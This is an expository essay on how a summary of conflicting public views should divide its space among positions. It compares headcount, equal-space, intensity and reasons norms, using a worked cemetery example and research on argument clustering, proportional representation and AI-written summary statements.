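# How much space each view gets when value disagreement is summarized: headcount, equal space, intensity or strength of reasons

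## What a summary of conflicting values has to decide

A council or ministry that asks many people what should be done may collect thousands of answers and pass a page or two of summary to the people who decide. Many of the answers conflict, often over values, meaning what matters and how much. Whoever writes the summary, whether a civil servant or an AI language model, has to decide how much space each view gets. The writer can give every view equal space, or allocate space by how many people hold a view, how strongly they care, or how good their reasons are.

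A *statement* is one person's written answer to the question. A *position* is a group of statements that the summarizer treats as expressing the same view, and a *minority position* is one that a small share of the people hold. *Emphasis* is the length, order, detail and wording that make a view prominent in the summary. A *weighting norm* is a rule for how much emphasis each position should get.

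Governments already face this problem at scale. English councils consult residents and developers on local plans, which set out where building may happen. These consultations can bring in thousands of responses, which take planning teams weeks to read and summarize, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a post from the UK housing ministry. Councils that piloted an AI tool found it very helpful with large volumes of responses but not a replacement for their officers' expertise, as MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports. Central government has used its own tool, Consult, on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector, according to Horton's *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (2025). The tool labels each response as for or against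 a proposal, lists themes and matches responses to them, and civil servants then write the report, according to DSIT's *Consult*, a record from the UK's science and technology department. The government plans a full rollout across departments in 2027, according to its notice *Consult* (2026).

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes how facilitators of citizens' assemblies must repeatedly summarize people's views during the discussion and then write a full account for participants, policymakers and the public.

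AI companies have begun asking the public how their systems should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible replies to prompts on which opinions differ. The company used their rankings and written reasons to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should act. It chose to emphasize preferences that the crowd shared, and acknowledged that for some disagreements no single default will satisfy everyone.

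### A town and its cemetery

To compare the rules, suppose a town asks 100 residents whether it should move an old cemetery to build homes, and the council wants a 400-word summary of the answers. The residents hold four positions.

| Position | View | People | Mean intensity (out of 10) | Argument rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Build: homes matter more | 60 | 3 | 0.5 |
| B | Keep the cemetery: the town promised the families | 10 | 9 | 0.8 |
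| C | Keep the site as green space | 25 | 4 | 0.6 |
| D | Build only if the descendants consent | 5 | 5 | 0.9 |

The numbers are illustrative. Mean intensity is how much the holders of a position say they care, on average. The argument rating is a score for how well their reasons support their view, and for now it does not matter who assigned it.

A different position ranks first in each column. A has by far the most holders but the lowest figure in both other columns. B's holders care most, and D has the highest argument rating but the fewest holders. C has the second most holders and isn't first in any column.

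### Why some views lose more than others

Suppose each resident wrote 80 words. The council then has 8,000 words of answers and room for 400, or one word in twenty. Cutting every statement by the same proportion would leave each resident four words, too few to state a view, even though it looks like the most neutral procedure. So the writer has to merge or drop statements, and either way some residents lose more than others.

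Proportional cutting would not be neutral even if it worked. It preserves each position's share of the original text, so it gives more space to positions whose holders wrote longer answers. That makes it a weighting norm too, based on length. Taking the first answers to arrive, or drawing answers at random, also determines how much space each position can expect.

Sometimes the weighting happens before the summary is written. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, an AI tool for following public comments at council meetings. The research team picked ten comments for each of four suggested issues, and the summary drew on exactly those ten, so a view missing from them could not appear.

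A language model that isn't told what to prioritize in a summary still favors some content over the rest. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measured these priorities by tightening the length limit, on the assumption that the least important content should be dropped first. Thirteen models summarized the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and the researchers checked which questions about each document a reader could still answer from each summary. For reports of clinical trials, even the ten-word summaries kept the focus of the study, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How common a topic was in the documents did not predict how well it survived. The models were consistent from one run to the next, but their priorities matched experts' ratings of importance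 only weakly, and asking a model directly what it considered important did not reveal its order of priority. The study tested models from 2024 and earlier on scientific texts and meeting transcripts, so its findings may not hold for opinions about cemeteries. Still, a council that gives a model its 100 answers with the single instruction "summarize" should expect the model to apply some order of priority that it may not describe correctly.

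Emphasis depends on wording as well as length, though length is easier to measure. Compare two sentences: "Some residents also voiced concerns about moving the existing graves" and "Families said the town promised them the graves would stay." Both have ten words, but the second gives readers a much clearer idea of who objects and why. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's AI model Claude should behave, lists selective emphasis among the ways of creating a false impression, along with technically true statements and deceptive framing. A summarizer can therefore mislead without writing a false sentence, even while giving every position its correct number of words.

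### Selecting statements or writing new text

An *extractive* summary consists of passages copied from the sources, while an *abstractive* summary consists of new sentences. *TalkLess* (2025), which describes a tool for editing recorded speech, gives an example. An extractive summary might keep two sentences, one saying that a meeting started at 9 AM and the other that the budget was over by 20%. The abstractive version reads "The 9 AM meeting revealed a 20% budget overrun." It is shorter and flows better, but it adds the claim that the overrun came to light at the meeting, which neither original sentence makes.

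Anyone who summarizes a disagreement by selecting statements has to decide what makes a statement worth selecting. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, define the task formally as choosing k of m opinions with a rule that scores each one. The rule might count the participants who approve of an opinion, or it might favor opinions that appeal to groups who usually disagree. Hafid and colleagues point out that such choices shape the result of a deliberation and that participants typically cannot see them.

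A summary made by selecting statements can only divide its space in whole statements. If it has room for five of similar length, a position can get 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so one that should get 5% gets either nothing or four times its share. Picking the five most popular statements also does not necessarily divide the space in proportion to popularity, because all five may express the same position.

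A writer composing new text doesn't have to include or omit whole units, since a position can get half a sentence. But this makes it hard to inspect how much weight each position received. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that decides the collective stance before putting it into words. The data are film reviews, and for about 40% of the films, critics gave directly opposed verdicts on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing. A language model reduces each review to a list of aspects with a positive or negative verdict on each. A formula then looks for the overall description closest to all the reviews together, and a language model writes up the result.

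Even here the norm is still present, in how the formula defines "closest". Suppose two critics liked a film's pacing and a third did not, and a description's distance from a review is the number of verdicts on which they differ. If "closest" means the smallest total distance, "good pacing" wins, because it contradicts one critic and "bad pacing" contradicts two. If it means the smallest distance from the furthest critic, the two descriptions tie, because each fully contradicts at least one critic. Aghaebe and colleagues average tied descriptions, so the summary would then report mixed opinions on the pacing. They present their approach as an alternative to majority voting, but it gives the majority's verdict when it minimizes total distance and there is only one aspect to summarize. The formula does let anyone see how "closest" was defined and change the definition.

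### Weights and shares

All four norms fit one formula. Give each position j a weight w_j. Its share of the summary is its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

share of position j = w_j / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

where n is the number of positions. Multiplying the share by the length of the summary gives the number of words. With two positions of weight 3 and 1, a summary of 400 words divides into 300 and 100.

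Only the ratios between weights matter, so weights of 30 and 10 give the same result. Because the shares add up to one, any space one position gains comes from the others. If a third position of weight 1 joins the two above, the division becomes 240, 80 and 80 words, and the first position loses 60 words although nothing about it or its holders has changed. The formula sets only length, so order, detail and wording need separate decisions.

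The definition of w_j depends on the norm. Under the *headcount norm*, a position gets emphasis in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Under the *equal-space norm*, every position gets the same emphasis. Under the *intensity norm*, a position gets more emphasis if its holders care more. Under the *reasons norm*, a position gets more emphasis if better arguments support it.

People who build and test summarizers have to choose among these norms, whether or not they name them. *REFER* (2025) describes a method that follows a headcount norm. One AI agent works out how frequent each opinion is in the sources, another checks the summary against those frequencies, and a third revises it until the two match. In the grading instructions for *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, one mark of a good summary is that it "gives comparable space to different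 political viewpoints", which is an equal-space norm. No summary of the cemetery answers could satisfy both norms, since twelve times as many residents hold A as hold D.

The way evaluators combine scores can also introduce a norm. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that language models tend to under-represent minority views. In that study, people wrote down their own opinion on a question and then rated from 1 to 5 how well a summary captured it. Averaging such ratings over a whole population gives each person equal weight, so a summarizer tuned to raise the average will learn to prioritize the views of large groups.

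### Values and facts

Suppose the residents also disagree about how many homes the cemetery site could hold. A surveyor can find out, and the summary's writer can then give the survey most of the space, largely regardless of how many residents had guessed otherwise. Giving a refuted guess equal space would be *false balance*, which means presenting two sides as closer in support or evidence than they are.

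No survey will establish whether new homes matter more than a promise to the families of the dead. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, the philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, which sometimes helps resolve disagreements in attitude. But people can agree on every fact and still want opposite things. Stevenson thought that ethical arguments usually involve both kinds of disagreement, but that attitudes matter more because they determine which facts are relevant and whether the dispute is over.

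Position B mixes a factual claim with a value judgment. Whether the town ever promised the families anything can be checked in the archives. If the council minutes contain no such promise, B's holders lose their main reason, and the summary's writer should report that. If the minutes do contain the promise, A's holders can fully accept that and still think homes matter more. Evidence can't settle that remaining disagreement, so the writer still has to decide how to divide the 400 words.

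Philosophers dispute how deep this contrast goes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, moral realists hold that moral convictions are beliefs that can be true or false, so they can treat a moral dispute much like any other factual dispute. On that view, one of the cemetery positions may be mistaken, and giving more room to the better-supported ones would resemble giving more room to the survey. Someone who thinks moral convictions express attitudes has less reason to accept the comparison. Even for a realist, a practical difficulty remains, because the town can hire a surveyor to count the homes but has no comparable procedure that all four groups accept for finding out what a promise is worth.

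Anthropic instead uses consensus as the test. Its constitution asks Claude to be factually accurate on politically sensitive topics and to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. An unsettled scientific question therefore gets the same treatment as an unsettled moral one, and a moral question on which nearly everyone agrees may not need several perspectives. The cemetery question clearly needs them, but the test doesn't determine whether the five residents who want the descendants' consent should get a clause or a paragraph.

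## Sorting statements into positions

We need a list of positions before we can apply the formula for shares. The cemetery example started with four positions, but a real council starts with 100 answers, and someone has to decide which of them express the same view. That decision can change how much space a view gets even if the weighting norm stays the same.

### Key point analysis

*Key point analysis* is one method for sorting arguments. A key point is a short sentence that states an argument in general terms, such as "Parents are not qualified as teachers." Someone draws up a list of key points, matches each statement to the key points it expresses, and counts the matches.

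The method comes from Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *From Arguments to Key Points*. They sampled 250 short arguments on each of 28 disputed topics, such as whether to ban homeschooling. A professional debater wrote up to seven key points for each side of each topic without seeing the arguments. Eight annotators then read each argument and marked every key point it expressed, or "none". An argument counted as matched to a key point if at least 60% of the annotators made that match.

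By this rule, 72.5% of the arguments matched at least one key point. Another 4.7% matched none, because at least 60% of the annotators chose "none". The other 22.8% were ambiguous because no answer reached 60%. One of these was that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views push their agenda on their children. More than 40% of annotators matched it to the point that parents are not qualified as teachers, and more than 40% to the point that nobody can regulate homeschools. The argument is clear enough, but it adds to neither point's count because neither match reached 60%.

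Arguments that matched no key point tended to be shorter and had an average quality score of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for those that matched one and 0.91 for those that matched several. Some unmatched arguments may be weak, but the debater had been asked for the points most likely to occur to people, so even a good argument was less likely to match if it was unusual. One unmatched but intelligible argument for banning human cloning was that the world is already overpopulated. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (2024) warns that discarding unmatched arguments, as one later method does, may make it harder to represent minority opinions.

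*Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for an expert. Its program picks short, well-argued comments as candidate key points, ranks them by how many other comments match them, and drops any candidate too similar to a higher-ranked one. In a survey of residents of Austin, Texas, 8% of comments matched the point that the city needs better public transportation, and 2% matched the point that electric rates are too high. Human judges accepted about 75% of the matches when the program assigned every argument in a test set to one of five key points, and more than 90% when it could leave out the 40% of arguments it was least sure of.

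Other systems group the statements first and then write a key point for each group. Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that language models substantially improve both kinds of system. The grouping systems they describe set a minimum group size and treat statements in smaller groups as ungrouped. One of these systems can then move the ungrouped statements into the most similar large group. A position that few people hold may therefore disappear from the list or be merged into a position they don't share.

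### Errors in the sorting

In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) argue that a sound analysis has to find the groups of arguments that share the same reasoning, describe each group, cover the whole collection without repetition, and only then count. They think most researchers set up such analysis wrongly by treating writing key points and matching arguments to them as two separate jobs.

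They checked an enlarged version of Bar-Haim and colleagues' data, which later researchers have used to train and grade their systems. On three test topics, human annotators judged that only 68% of the arguments matched to a key point expressed its reasoning, compared with 86% when a language model with no special tuning produced the key points and matches. Nearly half of the original key points were redundant. On one topic, the annotators also reviewed the arguments listed as unmatched and agreed with that label for only about a third of them.

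Redundant key points distort how space is divided. On whether routine child vaccinations should be mandatory, the list in favor had five key points. An annotator judged that four of them (vaccines are effective, save lives, protect others and stop diseases spreading) amounted to saving lives, while the fifth was about sparing children from suffering. If each key point gets equal space, saving lives takes up 80% of the summary. If the four are merged into one, it takes up 50%.

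These tests were small, with one annotator per topic judging the matches. The redundancy figure also depends on what counts as the same idea. Someone who thinks people owe it to their neighbors to get vaccinated could reasonably object to filing "protect others" under "saves lives". Shi and Cocarascu re-sorted the test data by having people correct a language model's draft, and annotators preferred the new version in all 15 comparisons. This is good evidence that the old sorting can be improved, though the annotators used the criteria that had guided the new version.

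The list of positions also depends on who happens to answer. Shi and Cocarascu drew two random samples of arguments about whether governments should regulate social media. Both contained arguments about free expression and harmful content, but one also produced key points about platform accountability and the other about crime prevention and user data.

### How finely to sort

Suppose the writer of the cemetery summary follows the equal-space norm, so each of the original four positions gets 100 of the 400 words. The writer might then split C in two, because some of its 25 holders want to protect wildlife and others want a place for recreation. Or the writer might merge B and C into "keep it", because the holders of both want to leave the cemetery where it is.

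| Sorting | A: build | B: promise to families | C: green space | D: build with consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four positions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C split into wildlife and recreation | 80 | 80 | 160 (80 + 80) | 80 |
| B and C merged | 133 | 133 shared with C | 133 shared with B | 133 |

Splitting C raises the total for green space from 100 words to 160, although no resident has changed their mind. Merging B and C cuts their combined space from 200 words to 133 and hides that they want the same thing for different reasons.

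The headcount norm doesn't have this problem. If C is split into 13 residents who care about wildlife and 12 who care about recreation, the two new positions together still represent 25 residents and get a quarter of the summary. In general, splitting or merging positions doesn't change their total space if the weight of a merged position equals the sum of the weights of its parts. Averages don't add up in this way, as headcounts do. If each position's weight is its mean intensity, B and C get a total of 248 words as separate positions, but 162 when merged into one position with a mean intensity of 5.4.

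Even under the headcount norm, splitting can remove a position if the summary has a threshold for inclusion. Suppose the council includes only positions with at least 15 holders. C, the green space position, qualifies with 25. If it is split into wildlife with 13 and recreation with 12, neither qualifies, and green space disappears from the summary. Merging has the opposite effect on B, which is too small to qualify alone but qualifies as part of a group of 35. Bar-Haim and colleagues applied a threshold of this kind when they removed 135 of 378 key points from their final data because each had fewer than three matching arguments.

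Uneven sorting can also mislead readers even when the counts are correct. In Bar-Haim and colleagues' homeschooling example, the most common point in favor of a ban, that schools develop social skills, has 61 matches, while the most common point against has 28. Yet the points against have more matches in total, with 115 across six key points compared with 105 across four. A summary that reported only the top point on each side would make support for the ban look much stronger than it was.

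Researchers have formal tests for these effects in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. *Splitting monotonicity*, defined in *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods* (2018), requires that if a rule funds a project, it still funds at least one part when someone splits the project into smaller ones with the same total cost and the same supporters. A rule that repeatedly funds whichever project adds the most approved spending fails this test. With a budget of 3 and two approved projects that cost 3 each, either could win. If someone splits the second into three parts that cost 1 each, the first project wins and uses up the budget. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) gives a matching test for mergers, which requires a rule to fund any project made by merging projects it funded. The splitting test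 assumes that supporters of the whole project support every part, which may not hold for opinions. A resident who wants the cemetery kept for its birds might oppose a football pitch there.

### Near-duplicates

Voting theorists have long studied a similar problem, called the *clone problem*. When each voter picks one candidate, several candidates from the same side may split that side's votes and all lose, even if any of them would have won alone. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, traces the formal treatment to Tideman, who in 1987 defined clones as candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. Tideman proposed that removing a clone should not change the result unless that clone was the winner, in which case a remaining clone should win.

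Near-duplicate statements can lose places in a summary in the same way if each resident may endorse only one statement. But if residents may approve as many as they like, near-duplicates can gain places, and rewordings of position A could take all of them.

Clones are common when a language model writes the options. Delemazure examined 2,581 cases in which five people ranked four model-written summaries of their group's opinions. In 36.5% of them, at least one pair of statements was a perfect clone pair, meaning that all five people ranked the two side by side, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. Some voting rules are safe against perfect clones, including instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. But Delemazure proved that with four or more options, instant-runoff and two other well-known rules lose this guarantee as soon as even a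 tiny share of voters ranks something between the two clones. In practice, they still did better than plurality. Where four of the five people ranked a pair side by side, the instant-runoff result survived the removal of either statement for 85% of pairs, and the plurality result for 73%.

One remedy is to count two positions as one when nearly the same people approve both. Hafid and colleagues measure the distance between two opinions as the share of participants who approve one but not the other. Opinions within a set distance are neighbors, and their selection method avoids choosing a neighbor of an opinion it has already chosen, unless fair representation of the participants requires it. When only a few opinions could be chosen, this produced less repetition than choosing the most approved ones. But the limit in their main experiments was very loose, at 0.8, so two opinions counted as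 neighbors even if 80% of participants approved one but not the other.

Approval also shows who accepts a statement, but not why. If all 35 residents who want to keep the cemetery approve both "the town promised the families" and "keep the site as green space", and nobody else approves either, the distance between the two statements is zero. The remedy would then merge B and C, causing the loss of information described above.

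Comparing the texts themselves is difficult because similarity comes in degrees and doesn't carry over from one pair to the next, as Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) point out in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*. A statement about birds may resemble one about trees, which may resemble one about shade for picnics, but the first and last have little in common. No single cutoff reliably separates duplicates from independent statements, so Berriaud and colleagues group the texts at every cutoff up to a maximum and average the resulting weights. In the simplest version, each group of equivalent texts gets the same total weight, which its members share equally.

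This protects a summary from people who flood a consultation. If one supporter of B submits 50 extra versions of the same answer, B has 60 of the 150 statements, and its share by simple counting rises from 10% to 40%. If each of the four positions counts as one group, B's share stays at 25% however many copies arrive. But A also gets 25%, although 60 different residents wrote its statements. The protection becomes the equal-space norm when it is applied to statements. Berriaud and colleagues designed it for social media feeds, where the number of posts is poor evidence of the number of people. A council that can check who sent each answer can remove repeat submissions and still count everyone who independently wrote a similar answer.

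Near-duplicates also matter when companies train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) showed that adding near-duplicate answers can significantly change what the standard method learns about people's preferences. They propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others.

### Conclusion, reason or value

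The writer also has to decide what two statements must share to count as the same view. *Facilitating Opinion Diversity through Hybrid NLP Approaches* (2024) distinguishes three levels: a person's stance for or against a claim, the arguments they give for it, and the values that motivate them. The cemetery answers fall into different groups at each level.

| Sorted by | Positions and number of people |
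|---|---|
| Conclusion | Build (60); keep (35); build only with consent (5) |
| Reason | Need for homes (60); promise to families (10); green space (25); descendants' right to decide (5) |
| Value | Housing (60); duty to families (15); green space (25) |

Sorting by conclusion makes sense if readers mainly need to know what people want done. It may be enough for a council that only has to vote yes or no, but it is a poor guide to compromise. An offer to create a park elsewhere might satisfy residents who hold C but would do nothing for those who hold B, and a summary that reported only 35 residents for "keep" would not show this difference. A tool that labels every response as for or against, as the UK government's Consult does, also has to put D on one side or the other.

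Sorting by reason assumes that each statement has a main reason that readers can identify. Annotators disagreed about this for the 22.8% of arguments that were ambiguous. Other statements clearly give several reasons, as 5% of Bar-Haim and colleagues' arguments did. If a resident mentions both the promise and the wildlife, the writer can count the answer twice, which gives that resident extra weight, or count half of it under each position.

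Sorting by value puts B and D together, because both think the town owes something to the families, even though D's holders would accept building. This method assumes that people who appeal to the same value mean the same thing by it. But *PAKT* (2024), which analyzed online debates, found that in a debate on banning hunting, the most common values were the same on both sides, but each side interpreted them differently. Such shared values may help people find common ground, but a summary that merged the two sides would hide the dispute.

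Values are also harder to identify, because people often leave them unstated. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) uses a scheme of 54 values in 20 categories, which leaves a lot of room for judgment. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) warns that majority labels can hide real differences in how annotators read an argument. A person's choices and stated motivations may also point to different values. Liscio (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, prioritizes the motivations and has the system ask the person about the conflict, but a council can't easily ask once a consultation has closed.

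For a dispute like the cemetery's, the safest default is probably to sort statements by conclusion first, then by reason. Key point analysis already does this when it lists each side's points separately. Sorting this way keeps B and C apart while still showing that they want the same outcome, and it requires less guesswork than labeling values.

A summary can also show more than one level. *From Key Points to Key Point Hierarchy* (Cattan, Eden and colleagues, 2023) arranges key points in a tree, with specific points under general ones. In hotel reviews, for example, "Housekeeping was fantastic" goes under "The personnel were great". For the cemetery, "keep it" could be a heading with the promise and green space beneath it. The writer would still have to choose which level to apply the norm to. Equal space for each conclusion gives "keep it" 133 words, or 67 each for B and C, while equal space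 for each reason gives B and C 100 each.

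## Space in proportion to headcount

The headcount norm rests on the idea that people are equals. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who saw democracy's key feature as continuing to respond to the preferences of its citizens, "considered as political equals". If a summary stands in for what people told the council, treating them as equals seems to mean giving each person's view the same amount of space.

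In the cemetery example, dividing 400 words equally among 100 residents gives each position four words for every resident who holds it. A (build) gets 240 words, B (the promise to the families) gets 40, C (green space) gets 100 and D (build only with the descendants' consent) gets 20. Any other division would give some residents more words than others.

Unlike majority rule, space in proportion to headcount gives minority positions a share. A's 60 holders would win a vote outright, but the other positions still get 160 words of the summary. D's position, however, gets only 20 words: "Five residents would accept building, but only if the descendants of the people buried there agree to move the graves." This states the condition but has no room for the reason behind it, so the summary omits the argument with the highest rating.

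### Proportional representation and the 80% rule

In research on summarization, *proportional representation* means that a group's share of the summary matches its share of the source material. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to algorithms that summarize a topic by selecting tweets. One dataset had 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, 62% of them by women. Women mentioned some serious side effects, such as heart palpitations, that men did not, so a summary with too few tweets by women could leave out a safety warning. Most existing algorithms gave groups a very different share of the summary than they had of the data, even though the groups' tweets were of similar quality.

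Dash and colleagues grouped tweets by who wrote them or which party they favored, rather than by the position they took. A summary could give men and women their exact shares and still leave out a view held by a minority of each.

In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to newly written summaries. They define *ratio fairness* as giving each group the same share of the summary as it has of the source, and *equal fairness* as giving every group the same share. Because few summaries match any target exactly, a group counts as underrepresented only if its share of the summary falls below 80% of its share of the source. This threshold matches the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators use to spot possible discrimination in hiring.

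| Position | People | Words by headcount | Minimum under the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: build | 60 | 240 | 192 |
| B: promise to families | 10 | 40 | 32 |
| C: green space | 25 | 100 | 80 |
| D: build with consent | 5 | 20 | 16 |

The minimums add up to 320 words, and the writer may put the other 80 anywhere. If all 80 went to D, it would have 96 words, almost five times its proportional share, and the summary would still pass. The 80% rule therefore protects groups from large losses but doesn't stop a writer from favoring one of them.

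Zhang and colleagues also measure a group's share of the source by word count, not headcount. If B's ten holders each wrote 240 words and everyone else wrote 80 each, B would have 25% of the source text with 10% of the residents, and ratio fairness would give it 100 words instead of 40. A council that wants to treat residents as equals therefore has to measure each group's share by headcount.

### Justified representation

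A council that selects five whole statements can't give a position 5% of the places. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposes a weaker guarantee, called *justified representation*, for elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. The guarantee can be applied to a summary by treating statements as the candidates.

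Suppose the council will select five statements, and each of the 100 residents marks every statement they approve. There is one place for every 20 residents, so any group of at least 20 who all approve the same statement has a claim to a place. A selection provides justified representation if every such group has at least one member who approves a selected statement.

For simplicity, assume that residents approve every statement of their own position and no others. A group has a claim if it has at least n/k members, where n is the number of people and k is the number of statements the council selects. A's 60 holders and C's 25 meet this threshold, but B's ten and D's five do not, so the guarantee does not cover them. B would have a claim only if the council selected at least ten statements, and D only if it selected at least 20.

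Aziz and colleagues showed that every set of ballots has a selection with justified representation, although several prominent voting rules can fail to find one. But the guarantee is weak, because a group loses its claim once any member approves a selected statement. If C's holders disagreed about wording and only six of them approved the statement chosen for C, the other 19 would be one person short of a claim.

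The guarantee also does little to limit how much space a group gets. In the cemetery example, one statement from A and one from C meet every claim, leaving three places free. The council could fill all three with more statements from C, giving a quarter of the residents 80% of the summary. Hafid and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same slack in real data. In its selections of eight opinions, one or two were typically enough to provide justified representation, and the guarantee placed no limits on the remaining three quarters or so of each selection.

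In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed *balanced justified representation* to deal with this. Each selected statement can represent only n/k people, which is 20 in the example. It must be possible to assign every resident to one selected statement, 20 to each, without leaving any group of 20 who all approve some statement in common but are each assigned to one they don't approve.

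Two statements from A can represent 40 of its 60 holders. The other 20 would be assigned to statements they reject, and they are numerous enough to complain, so A needs at least three places. One statement from C can represent 20 of its 25 holders, and the other five are too few to complain. The fifth place can go to any position. If each statement has 80 words, A gets at least 240 words and C at least 80, while B and D may get none.

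B and D could also share the fifth place if all 15 holders approved a statement about the town's duty to the families. The guarantee doesn't require the council to include such a statement, but a writer free to compose new ones could look for one like it.

### Paying for statements by length

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, replaces the fixed number of places with a limit on total length. Each person controls an equal share of the words, and a group can claim any statement that fits within its members' combined shares. In the cemetery example, B's ten holders can claim a statement of 40 words, and D's five can claim one of 20. The guarantee then matches the headcount norm's division again. A position is left out only when its share is too short for any statement.

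Boehmer and colleagues justify keeping the balance requirement with an example in which nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Without the requirement, two short statements of equal length would satisfy their guarantee, which they consider highly misleading. The balance requirement means that nine tenths of the space must go to the majority's opinion.

### Having a language model write the statements

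*Generative social choice* combines these guarantees with a language model that writes new statements. In the method Fish and colleagues tested, the model predicts how well a given statement would capture a given person's view, and it writes statements for groups of people who seem to agree. If 100 people are to get five statements, the method first looks for a statement that 20 of them would all rate highly. It adds that statement to the selection, sets aside the 20 people the statement suits best, and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

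Fish and colleagues proved that this provides balanced justified representation if the model does both tasks perfectly. The guarantee then covers every statement anyone could write, including ones no participant thought of. In practice the model makes mistakes. For pairs of ratings that differed, they found that GPT-4o predicted the right order 87% of the time.

The researchers tried the method on abortion policy in August 2024. A sample of 100 US residents, chosen to match the population by gender and 2020 vote, described their views in detail. The method turned the answers into five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their own view, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to make the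 average rating as high as possible.

Of these 100 people, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels. Only one gave a rating below "well", the midpoint. However, a much simpler method did almost as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers in a single prompt and asked for five statements, 78 people chose one of the top two levels and three gave a rating below "well".

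The researchers also looked for shared complaints by testing each set of statements against the other. The largest group that would have preferred a statement from the other set had five people for the new method's set and nine for the single prompt's, short of the 20 people needed for a complaint. The experiment is therefore good evidence that five statements can cover most American views on abortion, but only modest evidence that the elaborate procedure is necessary.

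The method with a word limit had a larger advantage in its own tests. Boehmer and colleagues tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and one set of comments by 41 people on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. The limit for each set was about 160 words, or two words per reviewer and four per Bowling Green participant. They compared the method with four simpler ones by scoring how well the statements assigned to people matched their views. Its average score was the highest on all four datasets.

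One of the simpler methods gave the model everyone's text and asked for a proportional set of opinions. The researchers tested the results by sampling alternative statements and measuring the share that would give some group a valid complaint. That share was 13% to 65% for the simple request, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 19% for the new method, so asking a model for proportionality evidently doesn't ensure it. However, GPT-4o did the scoring, and the researchers didn't ask the reviewers or the people of Bowling Green whether they felt represented. The alternative statements also came from the new method's own runs.

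Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for important decisions. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the model's, and the organizers would adopt the model's set only if no participant's statement revealed a valid complaint.

### Comparing ways to select opinions

Hafid and colleagues compared several ways of selecting opinions, including picking those with the most approvals, which may seem the obvious way to follow a headcount. They used data from Remesh, an online platform where participants write opinions and vote on a few of those written by others. A model fills in the missing votes. The participants were Americans answering six questions about protests, with 105 to 307 people per question. The researchers focused on two controversial questions, for which five randomly chosen opinions left more than 20% of participants without one they approved.

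They measured several things:

- *Representation*: how many participants approve none of the selected opinions, both overall and within political groups.
- *Consensus*: whether at least one selected opinion has wide approval in every political group.
- *Coverage*: how far the most neglected opinion is from the nearest selected one, judged by who approves each.
- *Redundancy*: how many of the selected opinions are near-duplicates.

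On the controversial questions, choosing the most approved opinions represented participants about as well as choosing at random, or worse. The most popular opinions tended to appeal to the same people, so each additional one reached few participants who weren't already represented. This rule also had the worst coverage at most sizes.

| Selection rule | What it gained | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
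| Most approved | Broad approval for each opinion | Representation no better than random; poor coverage |
| Bridging: highest approval in the least favorable political group | Most consensus; better representation than the most approved opinions | Usually less representation than the justified-representation rules; needs data on political leanings |
| Diversity: smallest coverage gap | Best coverage and least redundancy; good representation in medium-sized selections | No guarantee for any group |
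| Balanced justified representation, avoiding near-duplicates | Best representation with two or three places; little redundancy | Less consensus than bridging; less coverage than diversity |

The rules based on justified representation represented more people than choosing the most approved opinions did, and reached about as much consensus. Most results held up on data from a UK citizens' assembly, where participants had voted on every opinion in their group. The exception was that the most approved opinion did best when there was only one place, because no other single opinion can leave fewer people out. With more places, choosing by approval alone keeps adding opinions for people who are already represented.

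Two controversial questions are little evidence for ranking the rules, and nobody has shown that the differences would matter to participants in a live discussion. But choosing the most approved opinions fails because of how that rule works.

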